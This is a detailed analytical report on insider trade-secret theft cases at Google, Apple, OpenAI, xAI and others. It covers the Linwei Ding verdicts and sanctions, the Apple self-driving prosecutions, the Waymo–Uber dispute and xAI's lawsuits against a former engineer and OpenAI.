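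The jury may have accepted an even smaller number. The verdict form asked jurors to mark which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. His lawyers later wrote that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). The total of 112 is seven more than the number of documents, perhaps because prosecutors also presented each category as a combined secret, but this is a guess from the arithmetic. If the defence count is right, the figure of 105 documents fairly describes the accusation but overstates what the jury found.

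### Why the theft convictions stood

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents. Over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some documents had no confidentiality notice, the labelling was inconsistent, and some of the information had already appeared in patents.

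The access argument is serious, especially since prosecutors had said in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. A document that 160,000 people can open is not closely held in the ordinary sense, but a large company can share information widely inside its network and still protect it from outsiders. Google required employees to sign confidentiality agreements and use two-factor authentication, and it controlled access to its buildings. The patent argument was stronger for individual documents, because patents are public. These arguments may explain why the jury rejected so many of the alleged secrets, but it still convicted on all seven theft counts based on the remaining ones.

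Ding's other main defence was that nothing had come of the copying. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. That may well be true, but a theft conviction does not require anyone to have used the secrets, and an intention to benefit himself was enough.

In June 2026, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Zhisuan did not exist when the uploads began, but this mattered little because Ding was already looking for a better job in China. Chhabria had also rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

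### Why the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage

The espionage counts covered the same seven categories of secrets and the same period as the theft counts, from June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but they also required a link to the Chinese state. Chhabria had explained before the trial that helping the country's economy was not enough, because the intended benefit had to go to the government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests", as Courthouse News quoted him.

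Prosecutors did have evidence of dealings with the state. Almost all of it, however, dated from months after the last of the main uploads.

| Period | What Ding did with the files | His business activities |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploaded nearly 600 documents | Negotiated a post at Rongshu, a private start-up |
| August 2022 to early May 2023 | Continued uploading | Worked with Rongshu and pitched to private investors |
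| Late May to August 2023 | Shared the demonstration video | Applied to MiraclePlus |
| September to November 2023 | No theft charged | Met a state-owned company and officials of a government-backed technology zone; signed an agreement with a university institute |
| December 2023 | Uploaded 66 other files and downloaded the earlier ones | Applied to a Shanghai talent programme; Zhisuan planned to sell to state bodies |

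The state-owned company was Lingang Group. In November 2023, Ding messaged the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus also took part. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and part of China Mobile. The authorities of Shanghai's Xuhui district ran the talent programme, and Ding wrote in his application that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Talent programmes offer money or posts to people who bring expertise from abroad.

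These contacts suggest that Ding hoped to do business with the Chinese state by late 2023. They are much weaker evidence of what he intended in May 2022, when his main prospect was a job at a private company. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from what Ding did in autumn 2023 that he had intended to benefit the state that April. Casey Boome, a prosecutor, replied that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. The later evidence was relevant, since people sometimes reveal a plan only when they carry it out, but it fitted at least as well with a founder looking for money elsewhere after his first investors turned him down.

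Prosecutors also pointed to the download in December 2023. By then Ding had met the state-owned company and was applying to the talent programme, so little time separated the act from the evidence of intent. But prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft. After the trial, they described it as part of a continuing crime involving the same secrets. Chhabria thought the theft had been complete by April, and he would not uphold a conviction on a theory the jury had not heard. Fondo said the prosecution could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

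Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) reports that the judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. The evidence from the last months of 2023 merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Selling a service to a state body need not involve giving it the secrets behind the service, though the customer might still benefit from them. A case built around the December download would have avoided the timing problem, but it might still have failed for this reason.

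The ruling rested on the evidence against Ding and does not rule out convicting other private start-up founders of economic espionage. If Ding had written in May 2022 that he was collecting the files to build a supercomputer for a state-owned company, the same uploads could have supported a conviction. Without such a message, prosecutors have to infer intent from later events, and the inference gets weaker as the time between the uploads and those events grows.

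#### The comparison with Zheng

A conspiracy charge can make the timing easier to prove, as *United States v. Zheng* illustrates. Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer in New York state, worked on turbine technology and had business interests in China. Prosecutors said his Chinese companies received government support and dealt with state institutions. In 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2024.

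Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime and some act to carry it out. Prosecutors can prove the agreement's purpose from the partners' dealings throughout the conspiracy, and do not have to link that purpose to the day someone copied a particular file. Zheng's case also involved closer links to the Chinese state during the scheme.

Prosecutors did not charge Ding with conspiracy, though they could then have relied more on his messages with business partners in China. They would still have needed to show that the partners meant to benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria saw no sign that any of them worked for it. The evidence therefore probably explains the difference between the two outcomes as much as the choice of charge does.

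#### The government's appeal

Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal a jury's acquittal, but here the jury convicted Ding and the judge overruled it, so the appeals court could restore the verdict without a new trial.

The court will have to decide whether any rational jury could have reached that verdict on the evidence. Jurors deliberated for only about three hours before convicting on every count, which suggests that they did not find the question of intent difficult. But *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria described it as a rare case in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. For now,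 Ding remains convicted of theft but acquitted of economic espionage.

### A short sentence and a dispute over loss

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months. The defence wanted three months of home confinement, and the probation office recommended at most six months in prison, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report.

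The gap between these proposals depended largely on how much money Google had lost, or how much Ding had meant it to lose. US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for thefts that cause, or are meant to cause, larger losses. A stolen design is hard to value when the owner still has it and nobody has used the copy. Google had spent years developing its system, but it did not lose that investment when Ding copied the documents. It would have suffered a loss if a competitor had used them to win customers.

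Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended to cause any. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that they cited the judge's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. By their reasoning, the recommended sentencing range was zero to six months.

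Chhabria went above that range because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime, NDTV Profit reported. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Two weeks earlier, in the acquittal ruling, he had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. Both descriptions can be true because Ding was much better at collecting documents than at using them. The judge could sentence him for a serious breach of trust without finding that China had gained an AI supercomputer.

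Ding must also pay Google restitution of about $189,000. Reports of the fine differ. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gave it as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Soha and Miller, 2026) gave $2,500. Restitution repays a victim's losses, and Google still has the information, so the $189,000 is not an estimate of what the secrets were worth.

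### Sanctions on the companies

A US court can imprison an engineer in California, but it has little power over a company in Shanghai. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed on 5 January 2023, lets the government sanction foreign companies and individuals without a criminal conviction.

The Act applies to foreign persons who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of US trade secrets. The theft must have occurred on or after the date of signing and be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The Act also covers foreign persons who give significant financial or technical support to such a theft. Mondaq's *New Sanctions Authority For Theft Of U.S. Trade Secrets By Foreign Persons* explains that the president must impose at least five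 sanctions on a listed company unless a national interest waiver applies. The options include freezing the company's US assets, restricting its bank loans and barring Americans from investing in it.

The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against the Russian broker Operation Zero, its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates. The broker had allegedly bought zero-day exploits from Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor. These tools, which break into software through flaws its developer does not know about, were meant only for the US government and selected allies. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison the same day, according to Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-Of-Its-Kind Sanctions*.

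Williams and Ding were both insiders at American companies, but Williams sold his employer's secrets to a foreign buyer. The sale makes the harm easier to identify than in Ding's case, where prosecutors never proved a transfer of the documents, and it probably helps explain why Williams's sentence was more than seven times as long.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department stated that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of US trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. Ding's 2023 uploads and the December download fell after that date, but his 2022 uploads did not. Zhisuan did not exist as a company until October 2023, so the department's case against it presumably depends on Ding's actions as its founder or on a benefit the company received later.

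Any such benefit is hard to find in the trial evidence. Ding's claimed experience at Google helped him promote Zhisuan and may have helped it enter the incubator, which could count as a benefit. But he built no product from the documents, and it is hard to see how a start-up with three employees and an unbuilt platform posed a significant threat to the United States. The government can reasonably respond that sanctions can be justified before a threat materialises, since waiting for a working supercomputer would defeat their purpose. After the February sanctions, Steptoe noted that it was still unclear how officials would interpret "significant threat". The October decision suggests they are willing to read it broadly.

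MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. It said the sanctions had come without warning and that it was seeking to have them lifted. The denial conflicts with the State Department's statement that the incubator had provided seed capital in return for a stake. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for investment. One possible explanation is that the parties signed the agreement but the money never arrived, since Google discovered the scheme about five weeks later. Another is that MiraclePlus was denying only that it had invested directly, not that its affiliate had.

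China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research, investment and open cooperation, and said this progress had "nothing to do with the so-called ‘stealing of trade secrets’". The Ding case alone cannot settle such a broad claim. It provides good evidence that secrets can leave an AI company unnoticed, but very little that their loss helped China catch up, because prosecutors did not show that any Chinese company or government body had received the documents Ding stole.

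## Apple's self-driving cases and later charges against Google and OpenAI staff

Google let more than 160,000 people open many of the documents that Ding copied. Apple guarded its self-driving car project much more closely, yet US prosecutors charged three of the project's engineers with theft of trade secrets. That charge did not require prosecutors to connect anyone to the Chinese government. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty, and Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty. Weibao Wang flew to China almost five years before a grand jury indicted him.

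### Apple's "disclosure" system

Apple employees could not receive information about the car project until the company had granted them "disclosure". *Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot, 2018), the FBI's charging document against Zhang, describes the procedure. A colleague who already had disclosure sponsored the employee through an internal tool and gave a business reason. An administrator then approved or refused the request, and Apple recorded the result.

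Most employees with disclosure had to request access to the project's technical databases separately, but Apple gave it automatically to "core" employees who worked on the project full time. In spring 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees (3.7%) had disclosure, and about 2,700 (2%) could open at least one of the databases.

Apple's self-driving project had about 1,200 core employees by January 2019, according to the complaint against Chen, as reported in *Cracking the Code of Apple's Notorious Secrecy Efforts* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019). These employees could enter the building where the team worked, which had no sign or listing for the project.

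Employees also signed an intellectual property agreement before they started and took a yearly course on handling confidential material. Those on the car project attended in-person secrecy training, where Apple told them not to share information even with their families. Zhang attended this training two days after he joined.

These measures could not keep out people who needed the material for their work. Zhang and Chen were core employees, and Wang had broad access to the databases. Limiting access probably did make unusual activity easier to trace afterwards, because investigators had the records of about 2,700 people to consider instead of 160,000.

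### Xiaolang Zhang

Apple hired Zhang in December 2015 to design and test circuit boards that processed data from a vehicle's sensors. He took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be nearer his mother, who was ill. Later in the meeting he said he planned to work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric car company that was also developing self-driving technology.

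The supervisor thought Zhang was being evasive and asked someone from Apple's product security team to join them. Apple took back two iPhones and a laptop, cut off his access and began reviewing his network records the next day. The records showed a surge in activity just before he resigned.

| Database | Just before he resigned | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Database A | 581 rows of activity on 28 April and 28 on 30 April | 610 rows in the whole of the previous month |
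| Database B, which held technical documents | 3,390 rows on 28 and 29 April | 1,484 rows from July 2017 to March 2018 |

In two days Zhang generated more than twice as much activity in Database B as he had in the previous nine months. Each row is a log entry that can record either a search or a download, so these figures do not show how many files he took. The documents he downloaded covered subjects such as power requirements, the battery system and the drivetrain.

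Security cameras had also recorded Zhang on Apple's campus on the evening of Saturday 28 April, while he was still on leave. He entered the project's hardware and software laboratories and left less than an hour later with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

When Apple interviewed him again on 2 May, Zhang at first denied being there. After investigators told him what they knew, he admitted the visit and said he had sent project data to his wife's laptop using AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware laboratory, but said he took them before his leave began, so they may not have been in the box that the cameras recorded.

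Zhang said the hardware might have been useful in another job at Apple, and he had in fact been discussing an internal transfer, which never happened. He said he took the data because he was interested in the subject and wanted to study it. In June he told FBI agents that he had moved the files because he would have to return his work laptop and wanted to use them in future. His two reasons for taking the files are compatible, but neither meant he was allowed to take them.

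He returned the hardware and handed over his wife's laptop within an hour. One folder held about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's investigators later described about 60% of the data on the laptop as "highly problematic". But prosecutors based the charge on a single file, a 25-page set of electrical schematics for one of the project's circuit boards. Its first page carried a notice that the information belonged to Apple. It is much easier to prove that one marked document is a trade secret than to prove the same of a folder of mixed material, as the argument over Ding's files showed.

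FBI agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport on 7 July 2018, after he had passed through security for a flight to China. The US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) states that he had bought a last-minute round-trip ticket, although some later news reports called it one-way. He had told Apple that he was working from Xpeng's office in Mountain View, California, and planned to move his family to Guangzhou soon.

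#### A guilty plea and a 120-day sentence

Zhang first pleaded not guilty. He changed his plea on 22 August 2022, and the judge sealed the plea agreement, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022).

On 5 February 2024, Judge Edward Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release. The judge imposed no fine but ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution, an amount both sides had agreed on. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison, 9to5Mac reported.

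The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) show one reason for the short sentence. The government asked the judge to reduce Zhang's offence level under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines, which allows leniency for defendants who give substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else. The judge agreed and then granted a further reduction, known as a variance. The minutes do not name the person Zhang helped the government investigate, and they contain no evidence that it was another Apple engineer.

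Zhang also gave up his claim to items that agents had seized, including confidential papers from Apple and the chip companies Marvell and TSMC. His conviction covered only the Apple schematic, so the list of seized items does not establish how he got the other papers or whether they contained trade secrets.

### Weibao Wang

In May 2018, while investigating Zhang, Apple reviewed the access logs for the same project. The logs showed that Wang, a software engineer who had left on 16 April, had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. Apple may have found him because Zhang's case prompted a wider check, although prosecutors have not said so.

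Wang worked on software that helps label real-world objects, such as the cars and pedestrians in a recorded street scene. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), he accepted a full-time job in November 2017 with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. He resigned from Apple more than four months later without telling his supervisor where he was going. Apple funded the car project with its own money, so federal research security rules did not require him to disclose the job.

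Agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View on 27 June 2018, the same day other agents searched Zhang's. Wang told them he had no travel plans. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, on a flight that left San Francisco shortly before midnight. Agents arrested Zhang at an airport ten days later.

Prosecutors allege that Wang's desktop computer and external hard drive contained the project's entire source code. The six counts cover that code and five narrower sets of material:

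- software for tracking
- the behaviour planner, which in a self-driving system decides what the vehicle should do next
- the motion planner, which works out the path it should follow
- the design of the system's architecture
- descriptions of the hardware, including its power supply and inputs

If the allegation is true, Wang took much more than the circuit diagram in Zhang's case, which would help an engineer reproduce one board. A complete code base would let a competitor see how the parts of Apple's system fitted together, though the competitor would still have to adapt the software to its own sensors, computers and vehicles.

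The dates leave it unclear what Wang intended and when. Prosecutors date the source code count to August 2016, about five months after Wang joined Apple and 15 months before he accepted the other job. But they say the code on his devices was the version that existed around the time he left. He might have made a copy early and kept updating it, perhaps for ordinary work at first. The other five counts date from April 2018 and fit more easily with a plan to take material to a new employer.

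Most of the files had last been opened after Wang left Apple, while he worked for the Chinese company's subsidiary. This is stronger evidence of use than prosecutors had against Ding, who apparently never opened the alleged trade secret documents after uploading them. But it does not show that Wang gave the files to his employer, since he could have opened them alone at home.

The grand jury indicted Wang in April 2023, and prosecutors announced the case that May. Just Auto reported that he was still in China and that several outlets had identified him as an executive at Jidu, an electric vehicle venture between the internet company Baidu and the carmaker Geely. Prosecutors identified his new employer's parent only as "Company One" and charged neither company. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so the case is unlikely to reach a jury unless Wang returns to the United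 States or travels to a country that will extradite him.

### Jizhong Chen

Chen joined Apple in 2018, shortly after agents arrested Zhang. On 11 January 2019 a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace, the South China Morning Post reported. Chen had signed a strict confidentiality agreement about six months earlier.

Apple questioned him and learned that he had backed up his work computer to a personal hard drive, against company policy. The backup included about 2,000 files, among them manuals and schematics. A later search of the drive also found about 100 photographs taken inside the building, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Apple Engineer Pleads Guilty in Trade Secrets Theft Case* (2022).

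CNN (2019), citing the criminal complaint, reported that Chen told Apple he had downloaded the material as an "insurance policy" in case he lost his job. Apple then discovered that he had applied for two jobs elsewhere, including one at a Chinese self-driving car company. He had not mentioned that application when Apple questioned him.

The charge relied on two images: an assembly drawing of a wire harness (the bundle of cables that connects a vehicle's electrical parts) and a diagram of how the car's sensors worked with its other parts. Apple, the alleged victim, told investigators that disclosure of the data would be "enormously damaging", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019). No court had tested that estimate.

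Agents arrested Chen before he could board a direct flight to China. He had told Apple he was going there to visit his sick father. A judge released him after he surrendered his passport and posted $100,000 in bail. Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in February 2024, five years after the arrest, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

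A job application can show a possible motive for taking files, but not that the prospective employer asked for them. Pressman and Lashinsky's newsletter said Chen had allegedly tried to "peddle" Apple's information to a Chinese competitor. The other reports of the complaint describe only the application and the files, which is a weaker allegation.

### Xpeng's denial and the end of Apple's car

Xpeng denied any part in Zhang's theft. After his guilty plea in 2022, the company said it had "no correlation with this case" and no dispute with Apple, and that it respected intellectual property. Prosecutors never charged Xpeng, and Zhang's plea established that he took the schematic but not that the company received it. His planned job at Xpeng is evidence of motive, but showing a transfer would require further evidence, such as a message, a shared file or an Apple design in an Xpeng product.

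Apple dropped the car project in late February 2024, about three weeks after Davila sentenced Zhang. The company had spent years on it without selling a car, so it lost no customers to anyone who might have used its files. The secrets could still have been valuable, because a design from an abandoned project can save another company an expensive mistake. But the cancellation makes it hard to argue that the United States lost a lead in self-driving cars because of the thefts, and nobody has shown that the files improved a Chinese self-driving car.

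### Phone processor secrets

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, over trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The secrets concerned phone processors, including their security features, rather than the data-centre TPU technology that Ding took from Google.

Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to take confidential files, moved some of the material to Iran, and photographed computer screens. The defendants are presumed innocent, and an indictment requires much less proof than a conviction.

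Photographing a screen avoids many of the controls that companies use to detect copying. A monitoring system can record that an employee opened a document, but the phone that takes the picture doesn't have to connect to the company's network. The method is too slow for large amounts of data. Someone could photograph Zhang's 25-page schematic in a few minutes, but copying the 40 gigabytes on his wife's laptop this way would be impractical, and copying a file of model weights would be impossible.

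These secrets could also be used differently from those in the Apple cases. Knowing how a processor protects its encryption keys might help someone break into phones without having to manufacture anything. That is a reason to take the alleged link to Iran seriously, although prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, which would require proving more about the Iranian government's role.

### An interception charge at OpenAI

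In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with trying to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with trade secret theft or economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

An interception charge concerns how someone tries to listen to conversations, so prosecutors would not normally have to prove that the conversations contained a trade secret. Because the charge is for an attempt, they also would not have to prove that he heard anything. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would therefore show whether OpenAI had lost any know-how.

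The case is still relevant to how AI companies might lose information. Researchers discuss failed experiments and half-formed ideas long before they write them down, and file monitoring does not cover those conversations. But until the trial, the case belongs in a list of alleged insider misconduct, not in a count of trade secret thefts.

### A defence comparison

Chenguang Gong took secrets about sensor chips from a research and development company in the Los Angeles area, transferring more than 3,600 files. The technology was for the US government, which uses such sensors to detect nuclear missile launches, track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and help fighter planes avoid heat-seeking missiles. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* places the alleged theft between 31 March and 25 April 2023.

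He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*. Judge John F. Walter sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the department.

Gong and Zhang each pleaded guilty to one count of the same crime, but Gong's prison sentence was more than 11 times as long as Zhang's, while his restitution was about half as much. The longer sentence may reflect the military purpose of the technology Gong took, the number of files he took, and Zhang's help to prosecutors, but two cases are too few to say how much each contributed.

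Gong's case also shows that a defendant can receive a long sentence under ordinary trade secret law without a proven link to a foreign government. Prosecutors could treat the theft as a national security matter without an economic espionage conviction, which they failed to keep against Ding.

### The cases side by side

The table below separates court findings from prosecutors' allegations. Ding's entry is provisional because he is appealing his theft convictions and the government is appealing his acquittal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

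| Defendant | Access held | Material taken | What triggered detection | Intended recipient | State link proved? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (Apple) | Core employee with database access | Schematic for one circuit board; he also admitted taking other data and hardware | Evasive answers when he resigned, then a log review | Planned to join Xpeng, which denied involvement; no transfer proved | No; not charged | Guilty plea; 120 days |
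| Chen (Apple) | Core employee | Allegedly about 2,000 files, plus photographs | A colleague saw him taking photographs | Had applied to a Chinese self-driving car company; no transfer proved | No; not charged | Pleaded not guilty; pending in February 2024 |
| Wang (Apple) | Broad database access | Allegedly the project's entire source code and other designs | A log review after he left | Had joined the US subsidiary of a Chinese company; no transfer proved | No; not charged | Indicted; in China as of 2023 |
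| Ghandali, Ghandali and Khosravi (Google and other companies) | Jobs at technology companies | Allegedly phone processor secrets, partly by photographing screens | Not established in court | Material allegedly moved to Iran | No; not charged | Indicted in February 2026 |
| Alfozan (OpenAI) | Engineer | None charged; allegedly tried to intercept conversations | Not established in court | Not part of the charge | No; not charged | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
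| Gong (defence research company) | Engineer | More than 3,600 files, including sensor chip secrets | No trial, so no testimony on this | No recipient charged | No; not charged | Guilty plea; 46 months |
| Ding (Google) | Authorised access to internal documents | Data centre secrets | A tip from outside about his Beijing presentation | His own start-up; no transfer of the documents proved | No; judge overturned the jury's verdict | Convicted of theft; one day less than 12 months; appeals under way |

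The three Apple defendants and Ding used access that their employers had given them. The Apple engineers had all completed the company's secrecy training. University research security programmes also rely heavily on training, but Zhang's case suggests that it may do little to stop someone who knows the rules and has decided to break them.

In those four cases, discovery began with a person's suspicion or report, or with a later review. A supervisor became suspicious of Zhang, a colleague saw Chen with a camera, and an outsider told Google about Ding. Apple's logs had recorded Zhang's and Wang's activity, but investigators examined them only after Zhang had resigned and Wang had left. The logs were useful as evidence but did not prevent the copying.

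Two of the Apple cases concern hardware, Wang's concerns driving software, and Ding's documents described the infrastructure used to train large models. None of these defendants was charged with stealing the weights of a leading language model or the unpublished methods used to train one, which are the secrets that worry AI security researchers most. The cases are good evidence that insiders can take valuable technology from large American companies, but only indirect evidence about those secrets.

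These cases are a poor guide to how insiders usually steal, because the insiders who get caught may be the careless ones. Suppose 100 insiders copy files, 60 of them in a rush before resigning and 40 gradually over a year or more. If companies catch half of the rushed thefts and one in 20 of the gradual ones, they will find 30 rushed thefts and two gradual ones. Nearly 94% of the known cases would then involve a last-minute surge like Zhang's, compared with 60% of all the thefts. Ding, for example, copied files gradually and kept the main collection hidden from Google for about 19 months.

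Prosecutors' choices also make the criminal cases unrepresentative of trade secret theft as a whole. They charged Chen during what the South China Morning Post called an unprecedented US crackdown on Chinese corporate espionage, when an engineer who had applied for a job in China was more likely to attract the FBI's attention. An engineer who took the same files to another company in California might have faced only a civil suit or a settlement out of court. The criminal cases therefore cannot show what share of stolen secrets goes abroad. They also cannot show that companies lose secrets more often than universities, because they include only company insiders.

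## Lawsuits between AI companies over departing staff

Many disputes over departing engineers never become criminal cases, because the former employer sues instead. Civil suits therefore reveal some leaks, especially between American companies, that criminal cases miss. If the former employer also sues the new one, the court has to consider whether another company obtained or used the secrets, a question the Ding and Apple prosecutions left open.

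### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car group, where he worked from 2009. He resigned in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber bought later that year. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017. Waymo claimed that Uber had based its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, on Waymo's designs.

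Prosecutors said Levandowski had left Google with about 14,000 files. He and Uber maintained that Waymo's secrets never reached Uber's servers and that Uber did not use them in its cars. The companies settled in February 2018, Gizmodo reported. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, received Uber shares worth $245 million and dropped its remaining trade secret claims. No jury decided whether Uber had used the files, and the payment does not show whether it had, since a company may pay to end an expensive and embarrassing trial even if it did nothing wrong.

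Judge William Alsup, who presided over the civil case, recommended a criminal investigation, which was an unusual step, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A grand jury indicted Levandowski in August 2019 on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he began his sentence.

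Ding and Zhang both received shorter prison sentences than Levandowski, even though he took Google's files to another company in California.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen trade secrets to take to OpenAI. xAI said in its complaint that Li had sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also said he had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

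Li allegedly uploaded Grok's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI later said its secrets included the methods it used to train and fine-tune Grok. If xAI's allegations are true, Li took something much closer to training know-how than the infrastructure documents in the Google case or the car designs in the Apple cases.

According to Li's court filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. It required Li to hand over devices and accounts, and barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any confidential information he held. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

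Li's lawyers argued that telling xAI where he kept its data could help prosecutors convict him. Judge Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could invoke his constitutional right against self-incrimination in response to individual questions. A criminal investigation can therefore make it harder for a company to find out where its secrets went.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which had recruited eight of xAI's engineers and executives that summer. xAI accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to a personal device, and a finance executive of taking plans for expanding its data centres. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before joining.

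Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. xAI alleged that Li and Fraiture had used an encrypted messaging app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter and had downloaded files while negotiating their job offers. Lin found that this described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI, not what OpenAI had done. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) explains that xAI needed facts such as a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential files, a job offer that depended on handing them over, or signs of xAI's secrets in OpenAI's products or internal systems.

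The restraining order against Li also weakened the case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, Lin had no basis to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). That is a difficult standard for a company in xAI's position. Any proof of use would probably be in OpenAI's own records, which xAI could demand only in discovery, the stage when the parties must exchange evidence. But letting every suspicious company search a competitor's records would expose that competitor's secrets too.

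xAI's second amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. He had allegedly disclosed techniques that xAI used to improve Grok 4 after its initial training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* sets out two reasons why Lin found this insufficient:

- **Knowledge.** Li had allegedly shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential". OpenAI's engineers could have thought this referred to the confidentiality of the recruitment process, and xAI offered no facts that made this innocent explanation less likely.
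- **Acquisition.** xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received what Li chose to present. Lin held that a company must do something active to acquire a secret unlawfully.

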